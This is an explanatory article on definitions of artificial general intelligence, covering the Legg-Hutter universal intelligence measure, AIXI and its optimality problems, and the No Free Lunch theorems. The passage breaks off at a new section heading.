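# Does general intelligence require universality and optimality?

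## What "general", "universal" and "optimal" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system with broad cognitive ability, unlike a program built for one job. Researchers have never agreed on how broad that ability must be, or how good. The most demanding definitions require a system to perform well in every environment of some enormous class, or to make the best possible decision in each of them. Critics object that no human meets either standard, that no finite machine could, and that both are therefore poor goals for research. Some defenders answer that the ideals are yardsticks, which a real machine can approach without reaching. Others hold that a general system is one that could learn anything, which is different from being able to do everything. Much of the disagreement arises because the parties use "general", "universal" and "optimal" in several senses.

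### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on weapons, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud, a physicist, feared that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would automate military production so completely that a stand-off between equal powers would become unstable. He defined the phrase as systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used almost anywhere an operation would otherwise need a human mind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition.

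The phrase did not spread from there. According to Burnell and colleagues, Shane Legg coined it again in 2001, without knowing of Gubrud, for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing with Cassio Pennachin. Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, is one of those colleagues. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) recalls a discussion with several of the book's contributors, including Legg and the computer scientist Pei Wang. The book was published in the mid-2000s as *Artificial General Intelligence*.

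Its opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, contrasts AGI with "narrow AI", programs that show intelligence in one specialised area such as chess or medical diagnosis. An AGI would solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains, and would run itself. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the subject that is still updated, Wang (2007) explains that many in the field regard AGI as simply the original AI, with a "G" added to set it apart from work on single problems.

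So the original contrast was between broad and narrow intelligence. Neither early definition requires a system to succeed at everything, or ever to make the best possible decision. But the same book had a chapter on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that achieves the best weighted average performance across all computable environments. The stricter standards of universality and optimality have been part of the discussion ever since.

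### Agents, environments and policies

The stricter standards need more exact terms, most of which come from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). One of its examples is a repeated betting game. Two fifty-cent coins are tossed, and before they settle, a player guesses whether zero, one or two will land heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise.

The player is the agent. The environment is whatever tosses the coins, shows the result and pays out. In each round the agent sends the environment an action (the guess) and gets back an observation (how the coins fell) and a reward (a dollar or nothing). A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does next for every possible history of play. Two examples are "always guess one" and "guess one for fifty rounds, then guess whatever has come up most often". Legg and Hutter describe an agent entirely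 by its policy and do not specify what carries it out, which could be a program or a person pushing buttons.

With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. Always guessing one therefore earns fifty cents a round on average, and no other policy earns more. If each coin instead lands heads with probability *p*, two heads have probability *p*² and exactly one head has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so two becomes the better guess once *p* passes 2/3. At *p* = 0.9, guessing two earns 81 cents a round on average and guessing one earns 18. An agent that keeps a tally of the results will learn to guess two, while an agent that always guesses one will keep earning 18 cents.

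An environment is computable if some program, with as much time and memory as it needs, can calculate the probabilities of whatever comes next. The outcomes themselves may be random, so a fair coin qualifies, and so does a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. Some numbers have digits that no program can generate, and a coin whose chance of landing heads is such a number falls outside the class. Legg and Hutter exclude environments like this because no computer could run them exactly, and because most of them would have too little structure for an agent to learn from. The remaining class is still infinite and has no upper limit on complexity, and they know of no evidence that the physical universe lies outside it. Writers in this debate who refer to "all environments" usually mean all computable ones.

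### Four readings of the "G"

Wang lists four meanings people have given to "general". The first is that an AGI "can solve all problems". Wang calls this naive, and says critics have used it against the field although "no AGI research has proposed such an objective". The objective would be impossible to achieve, because there are clearly stated problems that no computer can solve in all cases. Alan Turing proved in 1936, for example, that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

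In support, Wang cites a 2007 text in which Wang and Goertzel rejected the naive reading and ascribed to AGI only "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". This claim is less modest than it looks, because it still covers any problem in any domain and changes only the kind of ability, from having solutions to being able to acquire them. Taken literally, it also conflicts with Turing's result, because experience can't help a program solve a problem that no program can solve. A charitable reader will take "any problem" to mean any problem that a machine could solve.

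The second reading is that an AGI can solve all problems that humans can solve. Wang notes that this reading is intuitive and popular, but that critics find it too centred on humans and on outward behaviour. Much recent work on measurement follows it. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, look for the breadth and depth of skill found in human cognition. Burnell and colleagues propose to test systems on ten cognitive faculties, from perception to social cognition, and to compare the results with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The second reading doesn't specify which humans set the standard. A system could be above the median person on all ten faculties or at the 99th percentile on all ten, and Burnell and colleagues treat these as very different profiles. Neither profile would mean that the system can solve every problem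 that some human can solve.

On the third reading, an AGI can solve all computable problems. Wang places AIXI here and says the advantage of this reading is its precision. Critics usually object that it is unrealistic because AIXI is not itself computable.

On the fourth reading, which is Wang's own, an AGI "can *try* to solve all representable problems", meaning all those it can express in its internal language. Wang's reasoning system NARS is the example. Critics call this reading vague, and the word "try" does allow too much, because a program that answered every question at random would also be trying, in a weak sense. Wang's *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on what the field should be, rules out such programs by also requiring a general-purpose system to adapt to its environment and work with insufficient knowledge and resources.

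### Doing everything, learning anything

These readings mix together two abilities. Universal competence is performing well in every environment of a very large class, such as all computable ones. Universal learnability is being able to learn any task in such a class, given enough time, memory and data. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction when it sorts definitions of AGI along two axes. One axis runs from systems that can do tasks to systems that can learn them. The other is the scope of those tasks, which can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important part of what humans can do.

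Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about this distinction in December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who co-wrote the Goldfeder and Wyder paper, had dismissed the concept of general intelligence, arguing that humans are specialised. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that a general architecture is in theory "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He was thinking of a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and said that human brains and large AI models approximate one.

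The coin game shows that an agent can be able to learn a game without being competent at it. Competence can involve learning, since a player who meets unknown coins has to learn their bias, but a measure of competence counts every dollar lost along the way. A measure of learnability ignores those losses. A player who needs a million rounds to notice that the coins are biased has still learned the game, but would play very badly for the first thousand rounds. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) notes that highly adaptive systems can potentially learn to achieve any goal, but are very inefficient.

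Being able to learn any task also does not imply being able to learn all of them. A child can learn any human language but will never learn all of them, because each one takes years and memory that the others would need. Similarly, a machine might be able to learn any task in an infinite class but be competent at only a few at any given moment.

Generality in the everyday sense is weaker than either ability, and it comes in degrees. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat him in 1997, would be useless until engineers had reworked it. This shows that Kasparov is more general than Deep Blue, but not that he could learn everything. Goertzel holds that no real system will have unlimited generality and that each will be unacceptably slow at learning some things. *Characterizing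 AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes a scale from G.0 to G.5. It places AlphaGo, which plays only Go, at G.1, Waymo's self-driving car at G.2, and the older chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3. The top grade, "fully general", covers the entire range of human cognitive tasks, which is a tiny part of the class of computable environments.

The word "universal" also causes confusion. Legg and Hutter call their measure universal because it covers all computable environments, but the agents it measures need not be universal in any sense. Every agent gets a score, and a lower score means less intelligence by that measure. A universal test is therefore compatible with intelligence being a matter of degree, which is why the ideal can be defended as a yardstick.

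### Optimal, and good enough

A policy is good enough if it meets a chosen standard. It is optimal if no alternative policy performs better, so calling a policy optimal is meaningful only once the measure of performance and the set of alternatives are specified.

Which of two agents is better in an environment can depend on how the measure of performance weights early rewards against late ones, and the environment does not determine that weighting. Legg and Hutter compare two agents in the same environment. One quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every round. The other explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second 36. The second draws level at round 640, and by round 1,000 it leads by 936 to 900.

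Whether a policy is optimal depends just as much on the rivals it is compared with. "Always guess one" is optimal with fair coins among players who know only the results of past rounds, but not if a rival can track the coins in the air with a high-speed camera. Any policy is optimal in a class that contains only itself. Even under the most abstract measures of intelligence, optimality depends on how the measure is set up. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, and simplicity depends on a reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to describe the environments. Bennett (2025) points out in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that a suitable choice of that machine can make any software agent optimal.

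Nor does "superhuman" mean optimal. The chess program Stockfish beats every human, and newer versions of Stockfish beat older ones.

Breadth and optimality are independent of each other. Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand positions, so a program can store a perfect reply to each and never lose. By that measure it is optimal, and no advance in AI will ever improve on it. It is also about as narrow as a program can be, with no move to offer on a board of four squares by four. (By another measure it may not even be the best at its own game: against a beginner, a program that takes risks to set traps might win more often.)

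The reverse case is a mediocre all-rounder, such as an assistant who keeps the accounts, translates letters and mends the tap, but does each less well than a specialist would. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat performance and generality as independent in their "Levels of AGI", a grid that rates systems on both and that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces. Stockfish is in the top row for performance and the narrow column. The ChatGPT of 2023 is in the general column but in the "emerging" row, for systems that equal an unskilled human or do somewhat better. AIXI combines full breadth with optimality, but only by definition and in theory.

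So an argument against one ideal may not apply to the other. A proof that no agent can be the best in every environment would not rule out an agent that is adequate in nearly all the environments it is likely to meet.

The main parties line up as follows:

- Legg and Hutter measure competence across all computable environments, as a score that any agent can have more or less of.
- Hassabis means universal learnability, in theory and with no limit on time, memory or data.
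- Wang means a system that can try any problem it can represent, and learns from experience under scarce resources.
- Goertzel means breadth and transfer to unfamiliar contexts, always in some limited degree.
- Burnell and colleagues, like Hendrycks and colleagues, take the range of human abilities as the reference.
- LeCun, with Goldfeder and colleagues, denies that humans are general in any meaningful way, and would replace the goal of generality with speed of adaptation to useful tasks.

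## The formal ideal of an agent that does best across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter built their measure by collecting psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, from Alfred Binet onwards, and looking for common features. Nearly all describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. Most mention success at some goal, and many stress learning, which implies that the individual meets situations it could not have foreseen. Legg and Hutter arrived at the informal definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". Their formal definition makes each part of that phrase exact and gives every agent a score. AIXI is by definition the agent with the highest possible score.

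### The Legg-Hutter score

A tester has to convey the goal without assuming that a dog or a program understands instructions. Legg and Hutter use reward to do this, as an animal trainer uses treats. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as it can. What earns the reward differs between environments, so winning at chess, escaping from a maze and guessing coin tosses all fit the same scheme.

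Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, which avoids the separate decision normally needed about how to weigh early rewards against late ones. The way each environment distributes this limited reward over time determines how much speed matters there. An agent's expected total reward in an environment, written *V*, lies between 0 and 1.

The results from all the environments must then be combined into one number. There are infinitely many computable environments, and equal positive weights would add up to an infinite total, so some environments have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter set the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. They illustrate it with a typical intelligence test question, in which the test-taker has to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer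 is 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 when *k* is 5. Both rules fit the data equally well, so 10 is the right answer only if we prefer the simpler rule.

To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K*, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A trillion random bits almost always have a *K* of about a trillion. For an environment μ, *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The score of an agent π is then

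Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment with bounded rewards.

The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which is different from its difficulty. An environment could produce extremely intricate observations and still give the full reward whatever the agent does. Its weight would be tiny, even though every agent would succeed in it.

Legg and Hutter check the formula against a series of simple agents. One that acts at random scores low. A slightly better one keeps a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation. If it also remembers its previous actions, it can master a game that rewards only alternating between "up" and "down". If it plans two steps ahead, it will climb a playground slide, which earns nothing, to get the larger reward for sliding down. The score generally rises with each improvement. Although Deep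 Blue plays chess superbly, it scores lower than even the simplest agent with a table, because it misses the most basic regularities everywhere else.

### A calculation with three environments

The effect of the weights is easier to see with only three environments, where *K* equals 2, 5 and 10. A specialist earns the full reward in the first and nothing in the others, while an all-rounder earns 0.6 in each.

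| Environment | *K* | Weight | Specialist's reward | All-rounder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 10 | 0.00098 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Score** | | | **0.25** | **0.17** |

The specialist scores higher than the all-rounder despite failing in two of the three environments. Environment A holds 89% of the total weight, so the all-rounder would need to earn about 0.89 everywhere to match the specialist. Deep Blue does badly on the real score partly because chess is a fairly complex environment. An equally narrow program devoted to the simplest environment would do much better. Breadth therefore improves the score only to the extent that the weight is spread over many environments, which the formula does not guarantee.

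Now suppose that the reference machine (the programming language in which *K* counts bits) has a short built-in command for C but needs a longer program for A, so that *K* is 2 for C and 10 for A. The specialist's score drops to 0.00098 while the all-rounder's stays at 0.17, so their ranking reverses even though neither agent's behavior has changed.

Switching reference machines changes *K* by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. Mathematicians often treat the choice as harmless for this reason, but a constant of 8 bits is enough for the reversal above, because it changes a weight by a factor of 256. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can reorder agents, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. They also admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to single out one machine as the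 right one.

Some critics object to the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the informal definition, which links intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula.

### How AIXI chooses an action

Hutter defined AIXI some years before the score, which grew out of a ranking of agents introduced with AIXI. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) assumes unlimited computing power and points out that this doesn't make AI trivial. A computer could play perfect chess by searching through all possible games, but driving a car would remain hard because nobody has stated the problem precisely enough for a computer to search for the answer. AIXI is an attempt at a single precise statement that covers every problem.

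In each round, AIXI first weights the possible explanations of what it has seen, which are all the programs that could be producing its observations and rewards. Each program's starting weight halves with every additional bit of length. AIXI discards programs that contradict the history so far. If a program assigns probabilities instead of making definite predictions, AIXI multiplies the program's weight by the probability it gave to what happened.

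Suppose the coin game had only two candidate programs: "both coins are fair", which is 3 bits long, and "both coins always land heads", which is 4 bits long. (Real programs would be far longer.) Their starting weights are 1/8 and 1/16, so the fair-coin program starts out twice as likely. Then both coins land heads five times in a row. Fair coins would do that once in 1,024 times, while coins that always land heads would do it every time. The weights become 1/8,192 and 1/16, so the always-heads program is now 512 times as likely.

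AIXI then predicts by averaging the surviving programs' forecasts with these weights. In this example, the average gives two heads a probability of more than 99.8% in the next round.

The agent then plans by working through every sequence of actions and responses up to the end of its horizon. It takes a weighted average over the environment's possible responses at each step and assumes that it will always choose the action with the highest expected reward from then on. In the coin game, with three guesses and three outcomes per round, there are 9¹⁰ possible sequences over ten rounds, or about 3.5 billion.

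Finally it takes the first action of the best plan, receives the response, and starts again with a longer history.

AIXI needs no separate rule for curiosity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, explains that an exploratory action attracts AIXI whenever the information gained is likely to bring more reward later. AIXI stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment.

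"Best" here means best on average, so AIXI doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks of each one, "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds any intelligent player will be saying yes every time, but the stranger plans to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and live. The intelligent choice is the one with the best prospects given what the player knows, even if it sometimes ends badly.

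Hutter had hoped to prove a stronger claim, that AIXI is "universally optimal". This would mean that it could solve any solvable problem and learn any learnable task, and that no program could do so in significantly fewer rounds. He left it to further work to make the claim exact and support it, and he already recognised that no single agent can do well in every environment. One fallback was to regard AIXI as optimal by construction. This is correct for the Legg-Hutter score, which is a weighted average of rewards. AIXI maximises the average under the same weights, so no agent can score higher. For the same reason, AIXI's top score is no evidence that the score measures intelligence.

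### Starting weights that make AIXI misbehave

The most damaging results about AIXI come partly from its inventor, Hutter. In the three-environment example, changing the machine altered the agents' scores but not their behavior. AIXI uses the weights to make its decisions, so changing the machine also changes what it does. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines how bad this effect can be. A prior here is a set of starting weights, and a universal prior gives every computable environment a weight above zero.

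For pure prediction, the choice of machine does limited harm. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, whatever the forecast was, so a poor prior causes a limited number of extra mistakes before the evidence corrects it. But an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. If its prior wrongly makes an action look bad, it may never try that action and never discover the error.

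Their first construction is the indifference prior, for an agent that cares only about a fixed number of rounds, *m*. The reference machine requires every program to begin with *m* arbitrary bits, and uses them to scramble the agent's first *m* actions. Averaged over all the scrambles, each action has the same expected reward. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural, since it has no programs of *m* bits or fewer, and the result no longer holds if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

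The dogmatic prior is more worrying. It can be constructed for any computable policy, however foolish. It puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates, an outcome Leike and Hutter call "hell". As long as AIXI follows the policy, this environment produces the same observations as the normal ones, so AIXI never sees evidence against it. AIXI will deviate only if it expects almost no reward from following the policy.

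With the threshold for "almost no reward" at 0.01, the punishing environment keeps a probability of about 99%. Leaving the policy can then be worth at most 0.0099, where full reward is 1. In the coin game with coins that land heads nine times in ten, a dogmatic prior in favour of "always guess one" would keep AIXI earning 18 cents a round. Two heads would come up in about four rounds out of five, and AIXI would predict them correctly but never bet on them. Leike and Hutter's example is predicting a sequence of bits, where a prior dogmatic about a policy that gets every third bit right makes AIXI do worse than tossing a coin. Other agents that learn by reweighting hypotheses can fail in the same way if someone is free to choose their starting weights.

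AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if its prior comes from one machine and the test's weights come from another. The weights can also be chosen to make a given AIXI score badly. For example, an environment could give zero reward forever after AIXI's first action and full reward forever after any other. If that environment has 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.99. Conversely, for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a machine whose weights give it nearly the highest possible score.

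The remaining standard of optimality, Pareto optimality, doesn't use weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy meets it too. Any policy and a rival that might dominate it must at some point choose different actions. There is a computable environment that leads to that point, then gives full reward forever to an agent that acts like the first policy and nothing to any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it doesn't dominate the first policy. Since this argument works for every policy, Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

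### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Leike and Hutter conclude that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or subjective. They call AIXI a "relative theory of intelligence" because it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, though they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard for AI. AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes. Extra exploration can help an agent overcome its prior, but it requires experiments that the agent has reason to think dangerous, and even then the agent can approach the best possible reward only in a weak, long-run sense. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard of optimality for a generally intelligent agent would be.

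Their machines are adversarial constructions, so the results don't refute Legg and Hutter's expectation that natural machines would mostly agree. But nobody has said what makes a machine natural. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how briefly they can simulate one another, and proved that no stable weighting of this kind exists. Another idea is to admit only machines that need short translators to and from some standard machine, but that leaves the problem of choosing the standard machine. This restriction may not exclude dogmatic machines either. With the threshold at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary one.

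Michael Timothy Bennett draws a more radical conclusion in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023). He compares the usual picture of AI with Descartes's theory that the mind acts on the body through the pineal gland. Software takes the place of the mind, and its interpreter takes the place of the gland. Bennett argues that success depends on the software, the interpreter and the world together, so any claim that software is intelligent in itself is subjective. On this view, what Leike and Hutter found is a symptom of a mistake that affects much of AI. Bennett therefore denies, in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, that AIXI is a universal upper bound on intelligence.

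Bennett is right that the ranking of programs depends on something outside the programs. But a ranking can still be useful once everyone has agreed on a machine, just as a race can be meaningful even if another course would have suited another runner. Bennett's alternative also has to fix something in advance. It describes body, mind and environment as one system, and derives an upper bound on how well such a system can generalise from examples. But the bound applies within a given "abstraction layer", roughly the set of distinctions that a particular body can make, and it assumes that all tasks expressible in that layer are equally likely. Bennett defends the equal weights on the ground that any others would imply that the environment favours some goals. That is a reason to choose equal weights, but Occam's razor is also a reason to choose different ones.

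### A standard that no machine can meet

No one could build AIXI, even with the perfect reference machine, because AIXI requires *K* and no program can compute *K* in every case. To be sure that a program is the shortest one with a certain output, one would have to know that every shorter program fails to produce that output. Some of those programs keep running without giving an answer, and Turing proved that no general method can determine which of them will eventually stop. Planning would be infeasible in practice even if *K* were available.

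Hutter therefore designed a computable relative, AIXI*tl*, which considers only agents whose programs are at most *l* bits long and take at most time *t*. By a version of the same ranking, it is at least as intelligent as any agent within those limits. Its computing time is of the order of *t* × 2^*l*, and for programs of up to 100 bytes, 2^*l* has 241 digits. AIXI*tl* therefore removes the first obstacle in theory but is no more useful in practice.

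AIXI is incomputable, but Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can come as close to its score as one likes. An agent could store AIXI's actions for the first *k* rounds in a table and do anything afterwards. If *k* is large enough, the later rewards hardly affect the score. The proof shows that such a table exists but gives no way to fill it in. Incomputability still prevents anyone from building AIXI by following its definition.

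The usual defence of AIXI is that Legg and Hutter present it as the upper bound of their scale, not as a design to build. They compare their score with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is a sequence with no regularity of any kind. No one can check for every possible regularity, so statisticians run a finite set of tests. If those tests were the definition, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. A definition of intelligence tied to a fixed set of tasks would have the same weakness, because someone could write a program just for those tasks. Legg and Hutter think researchers should look for better tests and keep the definition.

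This is a good answer to the complaint that the ideal is unattainable, but a weaker defence of using the ideal to measure actual agents. Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random, testing the agent in each, and replacing *K* with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build such a test, and note that the score is computable only in the limit, which makes a practical version difficult. Any actual test also requires choosing a reference machine, so Leike and Hutter's results apply to the approximation as much as to the ideal.

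Two other objections to the score are weaker. The No Free Lunch theorems concern averages that weight all problems equally, which the score does not do. Wang objects that intelligence is a way of coping with scarce resources. Legg and Hutter reply that intelligence is distinct from efficiency. On their view, a rat that reasoned as well as a human would be as intelligent as a human, but not more intelligent for having a smaller brain.

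### The end of a scale that starts with AGI

Genewein and colleagues show how the ideal functions in current work. Their subject is how AI might develop beyond human level, and they want a scale that extends that far. They define three points on it:

- AGI is a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first one to be superhuman at many tasks already, because current models are.
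- Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every domain of human interest. As a minimum, it would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time.
- Universal AI is AIXI, the theoretical end of the scale, which ever stronger ASIs could approach but never reach.

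The experts in the second definition have only the technology of 2010. Without a limit like this, the human standard would keep rising as people got better tools. In the extreme case, the experts could spend their ten years building an ASI and have it solve the problem.

Neither of the first two definitions requires universality or optimality. An AGI in this sense can be below the median human at some tasks, and an ASI only has to outperform people. The ideal serves to support the assumption that the three points lie on one scale, with a great deal of room above the human level. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the Legg-Hutter score literally, and they don't calculate a score for any system.

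They also warn against comparing AIXI directly with a finished language model. AIXI is a learning method that starts with no experience, so its proper counterpart is the procedure used to design and train the model. A fair comparison with the finished model would require giving AIXI the same training data. Even then, a more specialised method might beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, because AIXI's advantage is certain only as the set of tasks grows towards all computable ones.

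It is uncertain how much the theory can guide engineers. Genewein and colleagues argue that training a very large model to predict text can be seen as a limited approximation to AIXI's predictions, and that the theory would suggest adding explicit planning. But they accept that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't provide instructions for building a combustion engine. They also list a structural flaw. AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself incomputable, so it can't represent a world that contains itself or another AIXI agent. Recent work has extended the theory to agents that are part of their environment.

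They also note that the choice of reference machine is often considered irrelevant in the limit but may matter in practice. This point understates Leike and Hutter's results for agents that act.

Genewein and colleagues consider the objection that "all computable tasks" is too broad a class for measuring intelligence and for comparing machines with people. They suggest that one could restrict it to tasks of "current and future human interest". A strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. A softer version would keep every task but give more weight to those people care about, which one could do by choosing a different reference machine. The score's dependence on the reference machine would then be useful, because people could use it to specify which environments matter to them. But the score would then reflect a human point of view, and Legg and Hutter had counted its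 independence from one among its main advantages.

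## Why no agent can be best at everything

AIXI cannot be built, but several theorems bear on whether a buildable agent could do at least as well as any rival on every task. Few people dispute the proofs. Most of the disagreement is about the range of problems that each theorem assumes.

### No Free Lunch

The No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, are the best known of these results. A small example illustrates the idea. Mushrooms in a wood are small red, large red, small brown or large brown, and each of the four kinds is either edible or poisonous, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of edible and poisonous kinds. A learner finds out whether three of the kinds are edible and has to guess the fourth.

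Suppose both red kinds are poisonous and the small brown kind is edible. Exactly two of the 16 possibilities fit these facts, and they differ only on the large brown kind. Most people would guess that it is edible too, but if the two possibilities are equally likely, that guess has a 50% chance of being right. Any guess has the same chance for each of the eight combinations of facts the learner could have started from. Every learner is therefore right in eight of the 16 cases, including one who always guesses the opposite of what the pattern suggests.

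With more unseen cases, all learners have the same distribution of error rates, not just the same average. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives an example with eight possible situations. Every learner makes no errors in one, is always wrong in another, and has an error rate of one third in three and two thirds in the remaining three. Only guesses about unseen cases count in the theorems because, as Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, a learner could otherwise earn credit for repeating what it had already seen.

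Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search. Their problems assign one of finitely many values to each point in a finite space, like heights on a map, and an algorithm examines one new point after another in search of a good value. For any two algorithms *a* and *b*,

Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where *d* is the list of values found in *m* steps and both sums run over every possible problem *f*. Averaged over all maps, an algorithm that always heads uphill finds the peaks no sooner than one that always heads downhill. If every map is equally likely, the heights an algorithm has already seen carry no information about the others, so it makes no difference where it looks next.

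### Why the equal weights matter

Now suppose that only colour determines whether a mushroom is edible. That leaves four possibilities: all kinds are edible, none are, only the red ones are, or only the brown ones are. Any three kinds include at least one of each colour, so this one regularity is enough to make a learner who goes by colour always right about the fourth kind and the perverse learner always wrong.

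According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, when problems are equally likely, all search algorithms perform equally well on average only if the set of problems is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling the values among the points always produces another problem in the set. Real maps do not form such a set, because neighbouring points usually have similar heights and shuffling would destroy the hills. Igel and Toussaint report that only a negligible fraction of possible sets of problems are closed in this way, and that the sets people meet in practice are unlikely to be. The textbook account in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) also identifies the equal weighting of problems as the crucial step. Wolpert and Macready themselves said that an algorithm's success depends on how well it matches the problems that arise.

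Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, set out to measure how much real problems differ from the average problem. Random data almost never have a short description. The chance that some program can compress a random string by 20 bits or more is at most 2⁻¹⁹, or about one in 500,000. Goldblum and colleagues prove that a classifier can do noticeably better than guessing on random labels only if its program grows with the number of labels, which amounts to memorising them.

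Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on tables of data and on two standard collections of small photographs, then used the networks to compress the correct labels. For most of the tables and both photograph collections, the compressed labels took far less space than random labels would have needed.

In a harder test, the researchers used convolutional networks, which are designed for images and assume that neighbouring pixels are related. They converted tables on subjects such as airline delays into images in which each pixel stood for one column, so neighbouring pixels had nothing to do with each other. The networks still learned to predict the labels well. A mathematical bound based on the simplicity of the learned rules accounted for most of the networks' accuracy.

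They also tested language models on number sequences such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which are the values of (2 + *i*) × *i*. OpenAI's GPT-3 gave a sequence exponentially less probability as the shortest formula for it grew longer. GPT-3 might have acquired this preference from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested untrained copies of the older GPT-2, with random weights. These too produced simple, repetitive sequences much more often than chance would.

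The experiments are good evidence that networks and real data share a bias towards simplicity. They don't show that a network is the best possible learner for any of these datasets, and what counts as simple again depends on the language used to measure it. Nor can any experiment prove that future data will be simple, which is David Hume's problem of induction. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, does a bounded amount of computation on each input, so it can't carry out many simple algorithms.

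They mainly dispute the inference that every task needs its own specially designed learner, since one system can contain many specialized learners and choose between them. They calculate that if a program tested 100 million models on 20,000 examples and picked the best, there would be a more than 99% chance that the chosen model's measured accuracy was within 3.4 percentage points of its true accuracy.

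Under another No Free Lunch theorem, which Goldblum and colleagues take from a textbook, every learner does badly on some task that a different learner performs perfectly. This theorem doesn't average over tasks, so evidence about typical data can't refute it. But it guarantees only one such task for each learner, and that task may never come up in practice.

### Becoming optimal in the end

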